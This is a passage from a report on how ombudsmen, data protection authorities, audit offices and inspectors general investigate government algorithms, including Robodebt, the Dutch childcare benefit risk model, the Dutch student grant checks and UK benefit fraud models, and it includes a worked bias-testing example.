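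The case against Wilson rested mainly on the explanation of 1 March. She testified that until January 2017 she had believed the scheme did not average income, and had therefore accepted that no new law was needed. Yet she approved a letter in which the department gave the Ombudsman a very different reason. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that she must have known the letter was misleading.

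It did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors. It had made its findings on the balance of probabilities, while a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt, and key admissions to the inquiry could not be used as evidence in criminal proceedings. Felicity de Somerville, who lost A$11,500 from her bank account under the scheme, called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising" in Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

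### The 2025 Act

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made five recommendations about the Ombudsman. Parliament put two of them into the 2025 Act, which created the duty to assist and the power to read records remotely. The Royal Commission had proposed a duty to assist with investigations, but Parliament extended it to all of the Ombudsman's functions, including preliminary questions like those of December 2016 and later checks on recommendations. Parliament set no specific penalty for breaching the duty, but anyone in charge of an agency's premises who fails to give visiting investigators reasonable help commits an offence and can be fined up to 10 penalty units, the units in which Australian law sets fines. The Attorney-General can still withhold particular records by issuing a certificate.

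The power to search helps investigators find documents they do not know exist, as the tax inspector-general told the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee. Australia's national audit office already had direct access to agencies' computer systems, and the current Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, wanted the same access for cases where he suspected bad faith.

Anderson and the government differed over who should decide which records were relevant. In its explanatory notes to the bill, the government expected agencies to divide up their systems so that investigators could reach only the relevant records. Anderson replied that Robodebt had shown why his office must decide, and that an agency with doubts should raise them openly. Under the arrangement the government expected, a Social Services official who thought the 2014 advice irrelevant in February 2017 might have put it in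 a part of the system that the investigators could not open.

### Whether these powers would have changed the outcome

A formal notice would probably have produced the 2014 advice sooner. The Social Services lawyer told her colleagues that the Ombudsman was making only an "informal request" and that a formal notice would leave very few grounds for withholding anything. But the Ombudsman already had the power to issue one in 2017. The delay alone cannot explain what Glenn published, because the advice arrived only a week after Macleod's first deadline and almost six weeks before the report came out.

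With remote access, the investigators could have searched Social Services' email and might have found the draft in which officials admitted that they did not know why the department had changed its mind. Comparing that draft with the confident letter of 1 March would have shown that the explanation was unreliable. The investigators might also have found the lawyer's note of 16 January that "we can make an argument" for the practice, written before she had received her instructions in writing.

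They would have needed the right search terms, though. Officials called the same calculation averaging, smoothing or apportioning. The subject line of the lawyer's note referred to "smoothing income", so a search for "averaging" would have missed it. No search could have recovered what officials said by phone. The two departments held a teleconference on a Sunday to prepare for the first meeting with the Ombudsman, and the only written record of the call is one official's notes. To find out more, an investigator has to question the people who took part.

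The duty to assist might have helped with officials who read a request too narrowly but meant no harm. It would probably have had less effect on officials prepared to mislead an ombudsman, whom the public service code of conduct had not stopped either. One of the Royal Commission's simpler proposals, that an agency's lawyers oversee its replies to an own-motion investigation, may be more useful. In February 2017 the Social Services lawyers were right about the 2014 advice, but they left the decision to the policy staff. Oversight by lawyers would not guarantee honest replies, however. The Royal Commission criticised the chief counsel of Human Services for taking no action over the deception, although the National Anti-Corruption Commission later cleared her of corrupt conduct.

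The Ombudsman's staff reached the legal conclusion without any of these powers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cited Appendix A as evidence that they had understood the scheme despite the missing instructions. Proof of deception might have made Glenn more willing to publish the appendix or go to a tribunal, but it is hard to be confident of this because he did neither despite his own doubts. The 2025 Act does not require an ombudsman to publish what staff have found.

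In a plan released as *Robodebt Royal Commission Report* (2023), the Commonwealth Ombudsman undertook to keep a record of its communications with agencies during investigations, which was another of the Royal Commission's recommendations. The record would help later readers trace which passages of a report changed after an agency commented, and who asked for the changes.

### Whether the Ombudsman was entitled to stay silent

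In *The Ombudsman and Robodebt*, legal scholar Matthew Groves (2025) partly defends Glenn. He agrees that the office deserved strong criticism, but questions whether its failure to challenge the scheme's legality in public was a mistake that the Ombudsman was entitled to make. His defence has some merit, because an ombudsman cannot give a binding ruling on the law, and Glenn had two conflicting pieces of advice from the department responsible for the Act. If he had declared the scheme unlawful and a court had disagreed, he would have damaged his office's standing with every agency it oversees.

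The Royal Commission said Glenn could have published the draft text on legality without settling the question, even though he had not sent the matter to a tribunal. The New South Wales Ombudsman later took this bolder course with Revenue NSW.

The Royal Commission has the stronger case, mainly because Glenn told readers that the debts were accurate, a month after his own staff had concluded that the law did not allow the department to calculate them that way. An ombudsman may have good reason to leave a hard legal question to the courts and tell readers so, but Glenn did not do that.

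## Reading a risk model through its records: the Dutch data protection authority and childcare benefits

The Dutch tax office used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications to check. No official had written the points in this model, whereas officials had written the faulty rule in Robodebt. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, established how the model treated foreigners mainly from the model's records and interviews with the people who ran it. It published its findings in July 2020 in *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report on how the tax office handled applicants' nationality.

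### A tip, a denial and two visits

In April 2017 an informant told the authority that the tax office kept the second nationalities of Dutch applicants in Excel files. The informant also suspected that the office checked people with a foreign nationality more often than people who were only Dutch. A similar tip arrived in July. When the authority asked about this, the tax office's director-general replied on 18 July that his organisation had no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select these applicants for extra checks.

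The authority learned that this was wrong with the help of another oversight body. In February 2018 the National Ombudsman, whose 2017 report had not mentioned a risk model, opened an investigation into the risk profiles the tax office used for childcare benefits. He dropped it in December, but the tax office had sent him papers on the subject, and the authority asked for the same papers. They showed that the benefits system still held second nationalities, which it had copied from the population register before 2014.

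On 25 April 2019 the authority's investigators visited the tax office in Utrecht. They handed over a written statement of what they were investigating, demanded documents, and interviewed the director of the benefits department and several current and former employees. They also looked at the systems and found a person registered as both Dutch and Turkish. The director admitted that the 2017 answer about second nationalities was incorrect and that the answer about selection was not entirely complete.

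The investigators had come mainly to ask about second nationalities, but after what they found that day, they decided to examine every use of applicants' nationality in childcare benefits. They visited again on 27 January 2020, this time in The Hague, and questioned the director a second time. In all, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens made four written demands for information and documents. It also obtained information from the central government's internal audit service, which was examining the same department.

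### How the model chose applications

The tax office pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the final amount after the year ends. If it overlooks a mistake at the start, the parent may later have to repay a large sum. The director said the model was meant to catch mistakes before that happened.

The tax office began using the model in 2013 and trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application, or change to an existing one, with those examples. It used several dozen indicators, such as the number of children and the distance between the home and the childcare location. The more an application resembled the incorrect ones, the closer its score came to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

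One employee said that staff received the 100 highest-scoring applications each month. The tax office told the Ombudsman that staff in principle checked every application that scored above 0.8, and then the highest-scoring of the rest. If both descriptions are right, fewer than 100 applications a month normally scored above 0.8. The tax office could hold up payment on a selected application and ask the parent for evidence.

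The employees who checked these applications could not see which indicators had produced the score, so investigators could have interviewed all of them without learning that nationality played a part. A parent who complained would have known even less. The authority had to get its evidence from the people who trained and maintained the model, and from the records they kept.

### The scorecards

Training the model produced a scorecard, a table of the points for each indicator. The authority obtained the results of the training rounds and eight scorecards, dated March, June, September and December 2016, August 2017, May and October 2018, and April 2019. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

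On the scorecard for May 2018, the row labelled "av_nationaliteit" gives 8 points for the codes "1", "missing" and "unknown", and minus 1 point for the code "0". The row has no key, but the director told the investigators in an interview that not being Dutch raised the risk score, so code 1 must mean non-Dutch and code 0 Dutch. Without the interview, a reader might well take 1 to mean "yes, Dutch" and conclude that the model gave Dutch applicants higher risk scores. The investigators also needed the scorecard to check what they heard in the interview.

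The director also said that nationality alone was never enough for a high score, since an application had to score on several indicators. That was probably true, but nationality could still decide who got checked. Suppose two applications differ only in the parent's nationality, and each has 60 points from the other indicators. With the points from May 2018, the non-Dutch parent reaches 68 and the Dutch parent 59. If the lowest score in the monthly hundred is 65, staff check only the non-Dutch parent.

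A second problem with the same row is that a Dutch parent whose nationality was missing from the data would also have received the 8 points. This may have happened in practice. A tax office count for 2014, which Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reproduced in an annex, lists 1,621 childcare applications from people in the Netherlands under "unknown" nationality, but it does not show how the model coded them.

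The authority concluded from these records that the tax office had used the indicator from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The end date is slightly less certain than the start because the last scorecard with the indicator is from May 2018 and the first without it is from October. The tax office explained that the indicator had no longer helped to predict mistakes from mid-2018. The internal audit service also gave October as the end date.

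The authority rejected the suspicion that the model had used dual nationality as an indicator, because none of the eight scorecards has an entry for a second nationality. The tax office had also said that the model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, whatever other nationality they held.

A missing entry proves only that the model did not use the characteristic directly. Only a bias test could have shown whether other indicators, such as distance, still affected people with two nationalities differently.

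The scorecards also did not rule out the use of second nationalities elsewhere in the tax office. Its fraud team searched the benefits database for details of applicants after tips about possible organised fraud, and used a standard search form to request both nationalities. In January 2014 the team requested details of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013. The original tip concerned false tax deductions by 120 to 150 people, but the search returned 6,047 childcare benefit applicants, including some who were also Dutch.

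### Missing records

The tax office had not documented the model's training before March 2016. It told the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that the nationality indicator dated from 2013, which was an admission against its own interest. The authority nevertheless limited its finding to the period it could check for itself.

This made little difference to the fine, because the authority could fine the minister only for breaches from 1 January 2016 onwards. It matters more to a parent whose application staff checked in 2014, because there is no scorecard showing how many points the model gave her for being foreign, or whether those points were enough to put her among the hundred.

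More evidence was missing about the fraud team's searches, which were separate from the model. On 9 July 2013 an official ordered a monthly list of the nationalities of everyone involved in a benefit application. The order form survived, and the authority printed it in full. But the employee concerned said he had deleted all the searches because of the GDPR. A colleague found one result in his own files or mailbox, a table counting applications by nationality.

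The authority could prove from the form and the table that the tax office had ordered the lists and received at least one. It could not establish whether the lists really came every month, when they stopped, or what the employee did with them. It also could not rule out that the counts included the second nationalities of Dutch people.

The employee may have acted in good faith. Under the GDPR, organisations should not keep personal data longer than they need it, and a list of people by nationality is an obvious thing to delete. An agency can therefore destroy evidence of a privacy breach while trying to comply with privacy law. The tax office handled a later clean-up better. While removing second nationalities from its systems in 2019, it stored a copy of the data as of 12 September in a secure archive for the internal audit service and a government advisory committee.

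Some of the surviving records supported the tax office. The fraud team discussed its cases every two weeks but had taken minutes only since 2018, so the authority had none for earlier years. The authority read all the minutes from March 2018 to April 2019 and found no sign that nationality had influenced the team's next steps.

### The legal tests

The authority first considered two strict rules in the GDPR and decided that neither applied. One restricts the use of data that reveal race or ethnic origin. The authority reasoned that nationality alone does not reveal either, and that the tax office had not combined it with data such as country of birth. The other rule restricts decisions made entirely by computer. The authority concluded that the model did not make the decision because an employee reviewed every application it selected, even though the employee did not know why the model had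 selected it.

The authority then asked whether the tax office needed the indicator for its public task. Under Dutch law, foreigners living lawfully in the Netherlands can receive childcare benefit. The tax office may therefore look at nationality when deciding who qualifies, and the authority approved of that use. But the model's indicator only separated Dutch from non-Dutch applicants. The table compares the points from May 2018 with the legal rule, leaving aside all other conditions for the benefit.

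| Applicant | Can qualify for the benefit | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, with or without a second nationality | Yes | −1 |
| Citizen of another EU country, registered with a Dutch municipality | Yes | 8 |
| Citizen of another EU country, not registered | No | 8 |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU, with a valid residence permit | Yes | 8 |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU, without a valid permit | No | 8 |

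(Citizens of Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland count as EU citizens here.)

A German mother registered in Utrecht had as much right to the benefit as her Dutch neighbour but still scored 9 points higher in the risk model. The tax office could have used an indicator that combined nationality with registration or a residence permit, but the scorecards showed that it never had. Because this less intrusive method was available, the authority found the nationality indicator unnecessary and therefore unlawful.

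For discrimination, the authority applied a test with four conditions:

- the two groups are comparable
- the organisation treats them differently
- one group is worse off as a result
- there is no reasonable and objective justification for the difference

Dutch and non-Dutch parents were in the same position as applicants, but non-Dutch parents were more likely to be checked manually. The tax office had to prove that this difference was justified, and it failed, again because it could have used a better indicator. The authority therefore found that the tax office had discriminated by nationality. It did not find racial discrimination, because it could not show that the tax office had intended to distinguish by race or ethnic origin, or could have foreseen that it would.

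None of this required the authority to measure the model's accuracy. It did not calculate how many of the selected applications contained mistakes, or compare how often staff checked Dutch and non-Dutch parents. An indicator that helps a model predict mistakes can still be unlawful if the organisation could have reached its goal in a less intrusive way.

The authority's argument has a gap that statistics might have filled. It wrote that the combined indicator would have predicted more accurately who was entitled to the benefit. This is almost certainly true for residence, because the combined indicator restates the legal rule. But the tax office used the model to find incorrect applications of every kind, including those from parents who overstated their hours of childcare. The tax office's explanation for dropping the nationality indicator implies that the indicator had once helped to predict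 mistakes. Only data could show whether it had, and whether the combined indicator would have done as well. The authority could leave both questions open because the tax office bore the burden of proof.

Readers cannot tell from the report how many parents the tax office checked because of their nationality. At 100 applications a month, staff would have checked about 3,100 applications from parents of all nationalities between March 2016 and October 2018. By comparison, 543,000 to 634,000 households received the benefit each year.

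In its decision to fine the minister, the authority gave a much larger estimate, saying the breaches had affected hundreds of thousands of people, possibly more than a million. It counted everyone whose nationality the tax office had unlawfully stored or used, including people staff never checked.

### The fraud blacklist

The authority also investigated the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), a system the tax office used from November 2013 until February 2020 to record suspicions of fraud. It held the names of 270,000 people, according to Techzine's *AP fines Dutch tax administration for ‘unprecedented’ GDPR violation*.

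The authority's investigators received a copy of the database but not the application that staff used to access it (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021). An investigator with only the database can read what the tax office recorded about a person, but it is much harder to learn who could look up, copy or correct the entry. The authority learned this through a site visit and telephone interviews in 2020.

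Employees told the investigators that they could export entries from the list in bulk. One put the limit at 20,000 to 30,000 entries at a time, because the system crashed above that. The manual contained no restrictions on exports, and the employees said nobody checked afterwards how people had used the exported data. The authority also found that staff who followed up a suspicion did not usually enter the result in the system. A person could therefore stay on the list as a suspected fraudster after an official had investigated and found nothing wrong.

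In April 2022 the authority fined the finance minister €3.7 million for the blacklist (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2022). One of the largest parts of the fine that the state secretary listed for parliament was €1 million for having no legal basis for the list (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2022). The tax office did not appeal (Privacy-Web, *Belastingdienst gaat niet in beroep tegen AVG boete*). A year later the government acknowledged that the tax office should never have used the system (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2023).

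### What the investigation achieved in three years

The authority imposed the fine in the nationality case in November 2021, more than four and a half years after the first tip. The total was €2.75 million, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021): €750,000 for keeping second nationalities, €1 million for the indicator in the risk model and €1 million for the fraud team's searches. The authority set the last two amounts higher because those violations involved discrimination. It also held against the minister the false statements of July 2017 and the tax office's failure to answer a request for information after three extensions.

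The tax office had stopped most of the practices the report described by the time it appeared in July 2020. It had removed the indicator from the model about six months before the investigators first visited, and had taken nationality out of the fraud team's standard search form in February 2019, also before the visit. Its managers formally decided on 7 June, six weeks after the visit, to stop such searches. The investigation probably had more influence on the stored data. In May 2018 the benefits system held two nationalities for 1.4 million people, and the tax office removed the second nationalities of Dutch citizens between the summer of 2019 and the end of June 2020.

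The authority's main achievement was establishing what had happened and that it was unlawful. The minister accepted all the facts and conclusions, so the authority did not have to prove them again before imposing the fine. The tax office could not use the report to defend itself the way the Australian minister had used Glenn's report to defend Robodebt.

Much of the delay goes back to the letter of July 2017. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote that the false statements had misled it and complicated and slowed the investigation. The tax office did not correct them for 21 months. If the authority had demanded the model's scorecards in the summer of 2017, it could have found the indicator more than a year before the tax office removed it. Staff checked 100 applications a month, or around 1,500 in that time. But the investigators would first have had to know that the model and its scorecards existed.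 They could at least have asked for a list of all the software the tax office used to select applications, and for each program's records.

The authority also had to limit its investigation to finish it. On 23 June 2020, three weeks before the authority completed its report, the tax office disclosed another search that included nationality. It ran every week and picked out new applications sent from internet addresses in certain countries. The authority left this search out because examining it would have delayed publication. For the same reason, it did not extend the investigation to the rest of the tax office, although the state secretary had told parliament in May that other departments had also used nationality in risk models. The authority told the tax office to look for further unlawful uses itself and promised to monitor its work.

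## Testing systems against a written standard: audit offices and inspectors general

The Dutch data protection authority knew from a tip to look for nationality data, but auditors facing an unfamiliar system often have no such lead. One solution is to write down what any well-run system should have and then collect evidence on each item, much as auditors have long done with accounts. The Netherlands Court of Audit wrote such a standard for algorithms in 2021 and applied it to nine government systems the following year.

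### From definitions to questions

For *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the Netherlands Court of Audit began by asking ministries for their most important algorithms that predict what will happen or recommend what to do. Ministries named 86, but hardly any had a complete list, and officials disagreed about what an algorithm was. Answers are hard to compare if one ministry counts a simple decision rule and another counts only machine learning.

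On 22 September 2020 the auditors and three government bodies brought together about thirty experts in law, technology, policy, science and regulation to discuss the terms. The group decided that a single definition of each term was unrealistic, but that people could agree on its parts. The Court of Audit later divided "transparency", for example, into two questions on which an auditor can look for evidence: whether the owner can explain how the algorithm works, and whether the owner can account for the procedure used to build it.

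The resulting framework has five perspectives. Four have their own lists of risks, each paired with a question, while the fifth, ethics, is covered within the other four.

| Perspective | Example of a risk | Question for the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Outside experts build the algorithm and leave, taking their knowledge with them | Has it documented its agreements with suppliers? |
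| Model and data | The data contain a bias against some group | What has it done to rule this out? |
| Privacy | It collects more personal data than it needs | Has it limited the data to what the task requires? |
| IT controls | People who have left can still get into the system | Does it withdraw access when someone leaves or changes jobs? |

Most of the more than sixty questions require no mathematics. An auditor can answer the last one in the table by comparing a list of recent leavers with the list of active accounts. A few questions need a specialist, including one about target leakage, which occurs when a model's inputs reveal the outcome it is meant to predict. A fraud model that used "file sent to the fraud team" as an indicator would look very accurate on old cases but be useless on new ones.

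The auditors took most of the requirements from existing law and standards, including the GDPR and an international information security standard, which made the framework harder to dismiss as their own invention.

The auditors then tried the framework on three algorithms: a decision tree (a chain of if-then questions) that recommended which citizens' applications to check, a system that detected unusual objects for inspectors, and facial recognition at the entrance to a site or building. They wanted to improve the framework, so they published general observations and no verdicts on individual systems.

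The auditors could examine all three algorithms and concluded that an algorithm need not be a "black box" to an auditor. The organisation around it was often harder to assess. For two of the three, officials could provide little or no proof that basic IT controls worked. Where a supplier managed the algorithm, officials assumed the supplier had taken care of this. In another case, to comply with privacy law, the organisation had not stored the data, so the auditors could not check afterwards whether the algorithm had treated people fairly.

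### Nine algorithms in 2022

For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit chose systems that had a large effect on people or businesses and seemed likely to have problems. It also wanted a mix of policy fields and techniques. Every system had to be in use, which excluded the childcare benefits risk model that the tax office had stopped using in July 2020.

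| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Technique | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing agency (CBR) | Helps decide whether someone is medically fit to drive | Decision tree | Pass |
| Fine collection agency (CJIB) | Matches number plates to names and addresses for traffic fines | Data exchange | Pass |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to possible errors in social assistance | Data exchange | Pass |
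| Benefits department of the tax office | Helps assess applications for housing benefit | Decision tree | Fail: IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess applications for state pensions | Decision tree | Fail: IT controls |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Scores businesses' applications for Covid-19 support | Risk model | Fail: IT controls |
| Migration directorate of the justice ministry | Checks whether a foreigner is already registered | Search function | Fail: several risks |
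| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses the quality of passport photographs | Image recognition | Fail: several risks |
| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Learning model | Fail: several risks |

*Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), the Court of Audit's full report in Dutch, describes the method. Auditors asked each organisation to explain how it limited every risk in the framework and to support its answers with documents. They also held interviews and watched what officials showed them. At least two auditors rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. The organisation could then respond and send more evidence. The auditors then rated the safeguards again, and the whole team compared the ratings across all nine systems.

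The auditors then rated the risk that remained. An ineffective safeguard meant a high remaining risk by default, but they could lower the rating if the context or another measure made up for it. For example, they might rate the risk as medium if an agency had no formal procedure for changing a program, but only one employee could change it and a colleague tested every new version. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any important element, so good privacy protection could not compensate for poor access control.

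All three algorithms that passed were technically simple. The fine collection agency got names and addresses from the vehicle registration authority under a written agreement on service quality, and regularly monitored performance and disruptions. All three organisations also controlled who could use and change their systems, and could restore them from backups.

Three others failed mainly because they could not show that only the right employees had access to the data or could change the algorithm. The Court of Audit had criticised government IT controls for years before it looked at algorithms. Such a failure matters, even if it may seem minor beside discrimination, because the rules for housing benefit are part of a system that pays €15.8 billion a year to 5.7 million households, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer.

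The remaining three had several problems each. The identity office and the migration directorate had outsourced their algorithms without clear agreements on how to control them. The identity office did not know which characteristics its supplier's software used to judge photographs, so it could not tell whether the software rejected photographs of people from some countries more often. The police had not done a privacy assessment and had collected data on nationality that their calculations did not use. They also had no check for bias, although their model learned from past crime data, which could reflect where officers had patrolled most.

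### How the organisations responded

The state secretary for digitalisation asked the ministries' own IT and privacy officers whether the six organisations could keep using their algorithms while they fixed the problems. The officers said yes. Several organisations disputed the findings, and the Netherlands Court of Audit called the replies from the police and the migration directorate particularly worrying.

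The identity office told the auditors that it had received no complaints about its algorithm from citizens or the authorities that issue passports (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022). The lack of complaints is weak evidence of fairness, because people can rarely detect bias from their own case.

In June 2022 the justice minister told the Tweede Kamer that police conduct did not determine the data in the police's forecasting system, and that this limited the risk of reinforcing bias. The system is meant to help prevent burglary, vandalism and drug dealing, among other offences. The minister's argument is stronger for burglary, which victims usually report, than for drug dealing, which police often discover where they are already looking. Comparing the forecasts with victims' reports would have been a better answer.

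Members of parliament also asked the minister to explain the claim that the auditors should have used the Police Data Act instead of the GDPR (Tweede Kamer, 2022). A general framework is open to this kind of objection, and an auditor can avoid much of it by agreeing with the audited organisation at the start on which laws apply. But using a different privacy law would not have supplied the missing bias check.

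### What a pass leaves open

The audit assessed safeguards and did not measure results. The fine collection agency passed because it had sensible agreements and controls, but the audit does not show how many fines went to the wrong person. The pension system failed the audit over poor access control, though the auditors did not show that anyone had tampered with it or lost a pension as a result.

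Most of the nine organisations had not tested for bias, and the auditors did not run such tests themselves. The auditors wrote that they could not rule out bias in some of the algorithms. They established that six organisations, including the three that passed, did not use characteristics such as nationality or obvious substitutes for it. As with the childcare benefits scorecards, leaving out such characteristics does not rule out indirect effects.

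How well a framework works also depends on whether its users ask the hard legal questions. Robodebt could have scored well on documentation, access control and backups while raising unlawful debts. The Dutch framework includes a question on whether the algorithm complies with current law, but an auditor who accepted a department's selected legal advice as evidence would have made the same mistake as the Ombudsman.

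Because the auditors deliberately looked for risky systems, three passes out of nine do not mean that a third of government algorithms are sound.

### Bias tests and random samples

A bias test measures results directly. Suppose a municipality uses a model to select benefit claimants for fraud checks, and groups A and B each have 5,000 claimants. If the model selects 200 people from A (4%) and 100 from B (2%), people in A are twice as likely to face a check.

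If a model selects 200 people from one group and 100 from another group of equal size, the auditor should first check whether chance could explain the difference. If group membership had nothing to do with selection, about 150 people would come from each group, and a split at least this uneven would occur far less than once in a million selections. If the model had selected only three people, chance could easily explain a split of two to one.

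There may be a good reason for a real gap, so the gap alone does not prove discrimination. But the municipality has to give that reason and support it with evidence. It might argue that fraud is more common in group A and point to the results of its checks. Staff found fraud in 40 of the 200 cases from A and in 20 of the 100 from B, which is 20% in both groups, so the model seems equally accurate for each.

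These results cover only the 300 people the model selected. Nobody has checked the other 9,700, so the municipality does not know how common fraud is in either group. To find out, it has to check people chosen at random. Suppose it draws 500 unselected people from each group, checks them just as carefully, and finds 10 cases of fraud in each sample.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People the model selected | 200 | 100 |
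| Fraud found among them | 40 | 20 |
| People the model did not select | 4,800 | 4,900 |
| Fraud found in a random sample of 500 of them | 10 (2%) | 10 (2%) |
| Estimated fraud among everyone not selected | 96 | 98 |
| Estimated fraud in the whole group | 136 (2.7%) | 118 (2.4%) |

Fraud now appears almost equally common in the two groups, which does not justify checking people in A twice as often as people in B. The burden on honest people is also unequal, since staff checked 160 people in A who had done nothing wrong and 80 in B. The 20% success rate did not reveal these problems because it was the same for both groups.

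The estimates are rough. With 10 cases in a sample of 500, the true rate among unselected people could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%. The municipality would need larger samples to say that the groups hardly differ. Random checks also burden honest people, 980 of whom have to go through one in this example. An auditor can reduce the burden by using checks that need only a file or a payslip, if these can detect the fraud in question.

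### The Dutch student grant checks

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, paid a larger grant to students who lived away from their parents. Inspectors visited some students at home to check that they really lived there. According to a briefing by Amnesty International, DUO used a risk profile from 2012 to 2023 to help choose whom to investigate. Students in vocational education received higher risk scores than those at universities, and so did students who lived close to their parents. The profile did not use students' origin.

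The first warning came from 32 lawyers, who described 376 court cases about alleged misuse of the grant for a survey reported in Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023). They said the student had a migrant background in 367 of the cases, or 98%. DUO lost one case in four.

The alarming figure came from a survey that covered only students who had gone to court with one of these lawyers. The survey was not a bias test, because it left out everyone who had passed a check or accepted the agency's decision.

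The education minister stopped the use of the risk profile and commissioned the accounting and consulting firm PwC to investigate. DUO switched to random selection, which gave every student the same chance of being checked, according to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. Random selection also lets the agency learn how common misuse is among students it would previously have ignored.

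In March 2024 PwC reported indirect discrimination, meaning that neutral-looking criteria had affected one group more than others. One criterion was how far students lived from their parents. NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024) explains that students with a migration background usually lived closer to their parents, so the profile flagged them more often. PwC also found that DUO's staff had contributed through their own choices about whom to investigate further (DutchNews.nl, 2024), which an audit of the software alone would have missed.

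PwC had no reliable figures on students' origins and had to work from surnames. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, had data on migration background. In May 2024 it gave DUO and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, totals for more than 300,000 students from 2014 to 2022, according to Algorithm Audit's *DUO CUB*. The totals allowed comparisons between groups without giving DUO individual students' origins.

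The new figures confirmed the disparity. Students of non-European descent received more home visits than others even when their risk scores were low, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The risk score therefore cannot explain the whole gap, which is consistent with PwC's finding about the staff. If DUO had repaired only the profile, some of the discrimination would probably have continued.

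In October 2024 a Dutch court ruled that evidence from a discriminatory checking process was invalid. In November the Dutch data protection authority published its finding that DUO had violated the GDPR. By then a consultancy, a non-profit and the statistics office had done the main statistical work. An oversight body can obtain a sound bias test without running it if someone else has both the data and the skill.

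### Benefit fraud models in the United Kingdom

In the UK, auditors and members of parliament pressed the Department for Work and Pensions to do its own testing of a machine learning model that it used to pick out possibly fraudulent requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. In its July 2023 report on the department's accounts, the National Audit Office wrote that the department had limited ability to test the model for unfair effects on groups that equality law protects. Claimants did not always answer optional questions about their background, which was one obstacle to testing.

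The Public Accounts Committee, which takes up the audit office's findings in parliament, concluded in December 2023 that the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning on claimants. The department completed a fairness analysis in February 2024. It became public in December 2024, when the Guardian reported on a copy that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained under freedom of information law.

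The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department said these raised no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because a member of staff always made the final decision on a payment. This may prevent a wrongful refusal, but a check can still delay an honest claimant's payment. The analysis did not cover race or sex, and the published copy did not show which nationalities or age groups the model had selected more often. Outsiders could see that disparities existed but could not judge the department's reasons for them.

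### Inspectors general

In July 2026, Australia's Inspector-General of Taxation, who is also the Tax Ombudsman, published a review of bias at the tax office, titled *Review of ATO controls for managing the risk of bias*. The review grew out of a single old complaint that had revealed prejudiced conduct in several teams but could not show whether the problem was systemic.

The Tax Ombudsman's *Bias isn't always seen* (2026) reviewed officers' judgement and did not examine algorithms. Its main concern is that a label such as "high risk" may influence how officers read everything a taxpayer does afterwards. The review excluded bias by gender, age, race or religion. Its findings still matter for risk models, because officers also receive their scores as labels.

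The reviewers looked at four programmes that handle serious cases and compared their safeguards with the risk of bias. The tax office had strengthened its safeguards over the past 10 to 15 years. For example, one team selects taxpayers and another investigates them, and panels of senior officers review some important decisions. But the reviewers found no internal assessment in the past five years of whether these safeguards prevented bias. Quality reviewers had to judge whether officers had investigated a case "fairly and without bias", yet their guidance did not explain how to recognise bias.

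For three kinds of high-impact action, the tax office had recorded only ten breaches of procedure in five years. It had recorded none for the 75% penalty imposed on people who intentionally disregard tax law. These counts alone don't show whether officers followed procedure almost perfectly or the tax office was poor at detecting breaches.

The Tax Ombudsman did not test whether the safeguards worked, because doing so was outside the review's scope and beyond the office's limited resources. One affordable test would be to give officers the same case file, label it "high risk" for half of them, and compare their decisions. The review instead recommended that the tax office check its own safeguards and close the gaps. The tax office accepted both recommendations (ATO, 2026), although some people who made submissions had complained that it already assessed its own work.

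American inspectors general can audit AI against a framework that the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress, published in 2021. The framework is organised around governance, data, performance and monitoring. In January 2025 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported on how that department governed its AI. The department had appointed a chief AI officer and issued guidance, but the inspector general concluded that it needed to do more to ensure appropriate use, and made 20 recommendations. Like the Dutch and Australian reviews, this audit concentrated on how an organisation manages its risks, so a person singled out by a biased model would still need someone to test the model's results.

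## Hiring technical staff and sharing them between regulators

A bias test like the one in the invented municipality needs someone who can handle data on 10,000 claimants and knows how large a sample to draw. An oversight body can hire such a person, train one of its investigators, borrow a specialist from a pool that several regulators share, or pay an outside expert.

| | Cost | Speed | Independence | What is lost when the expert leaves |
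|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal unit | Salaries every year, with or without a suitable case | Slow to build, then available the same day | Answers only to the oversight body | Memory of past cases, and a large share of a small unit's skill |
| Trained investigators | Course fees and time away from casework | Weeks for the basics, years for statistics or programming | Same as for any investigator | Little, if several colleagues took the same course |
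| Shared pool | Split between bodies or paid by the state | Depends on how many others are waiting | Depends on who runs the pool | The pool can send someone else, who has to learn the case |
| Contractors and researchers | A fee for each project | Quick once a contract and access to data are in place | Other clients or funders may have an interest | Everything that is not in the report, the code or the notes |

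### Internal units

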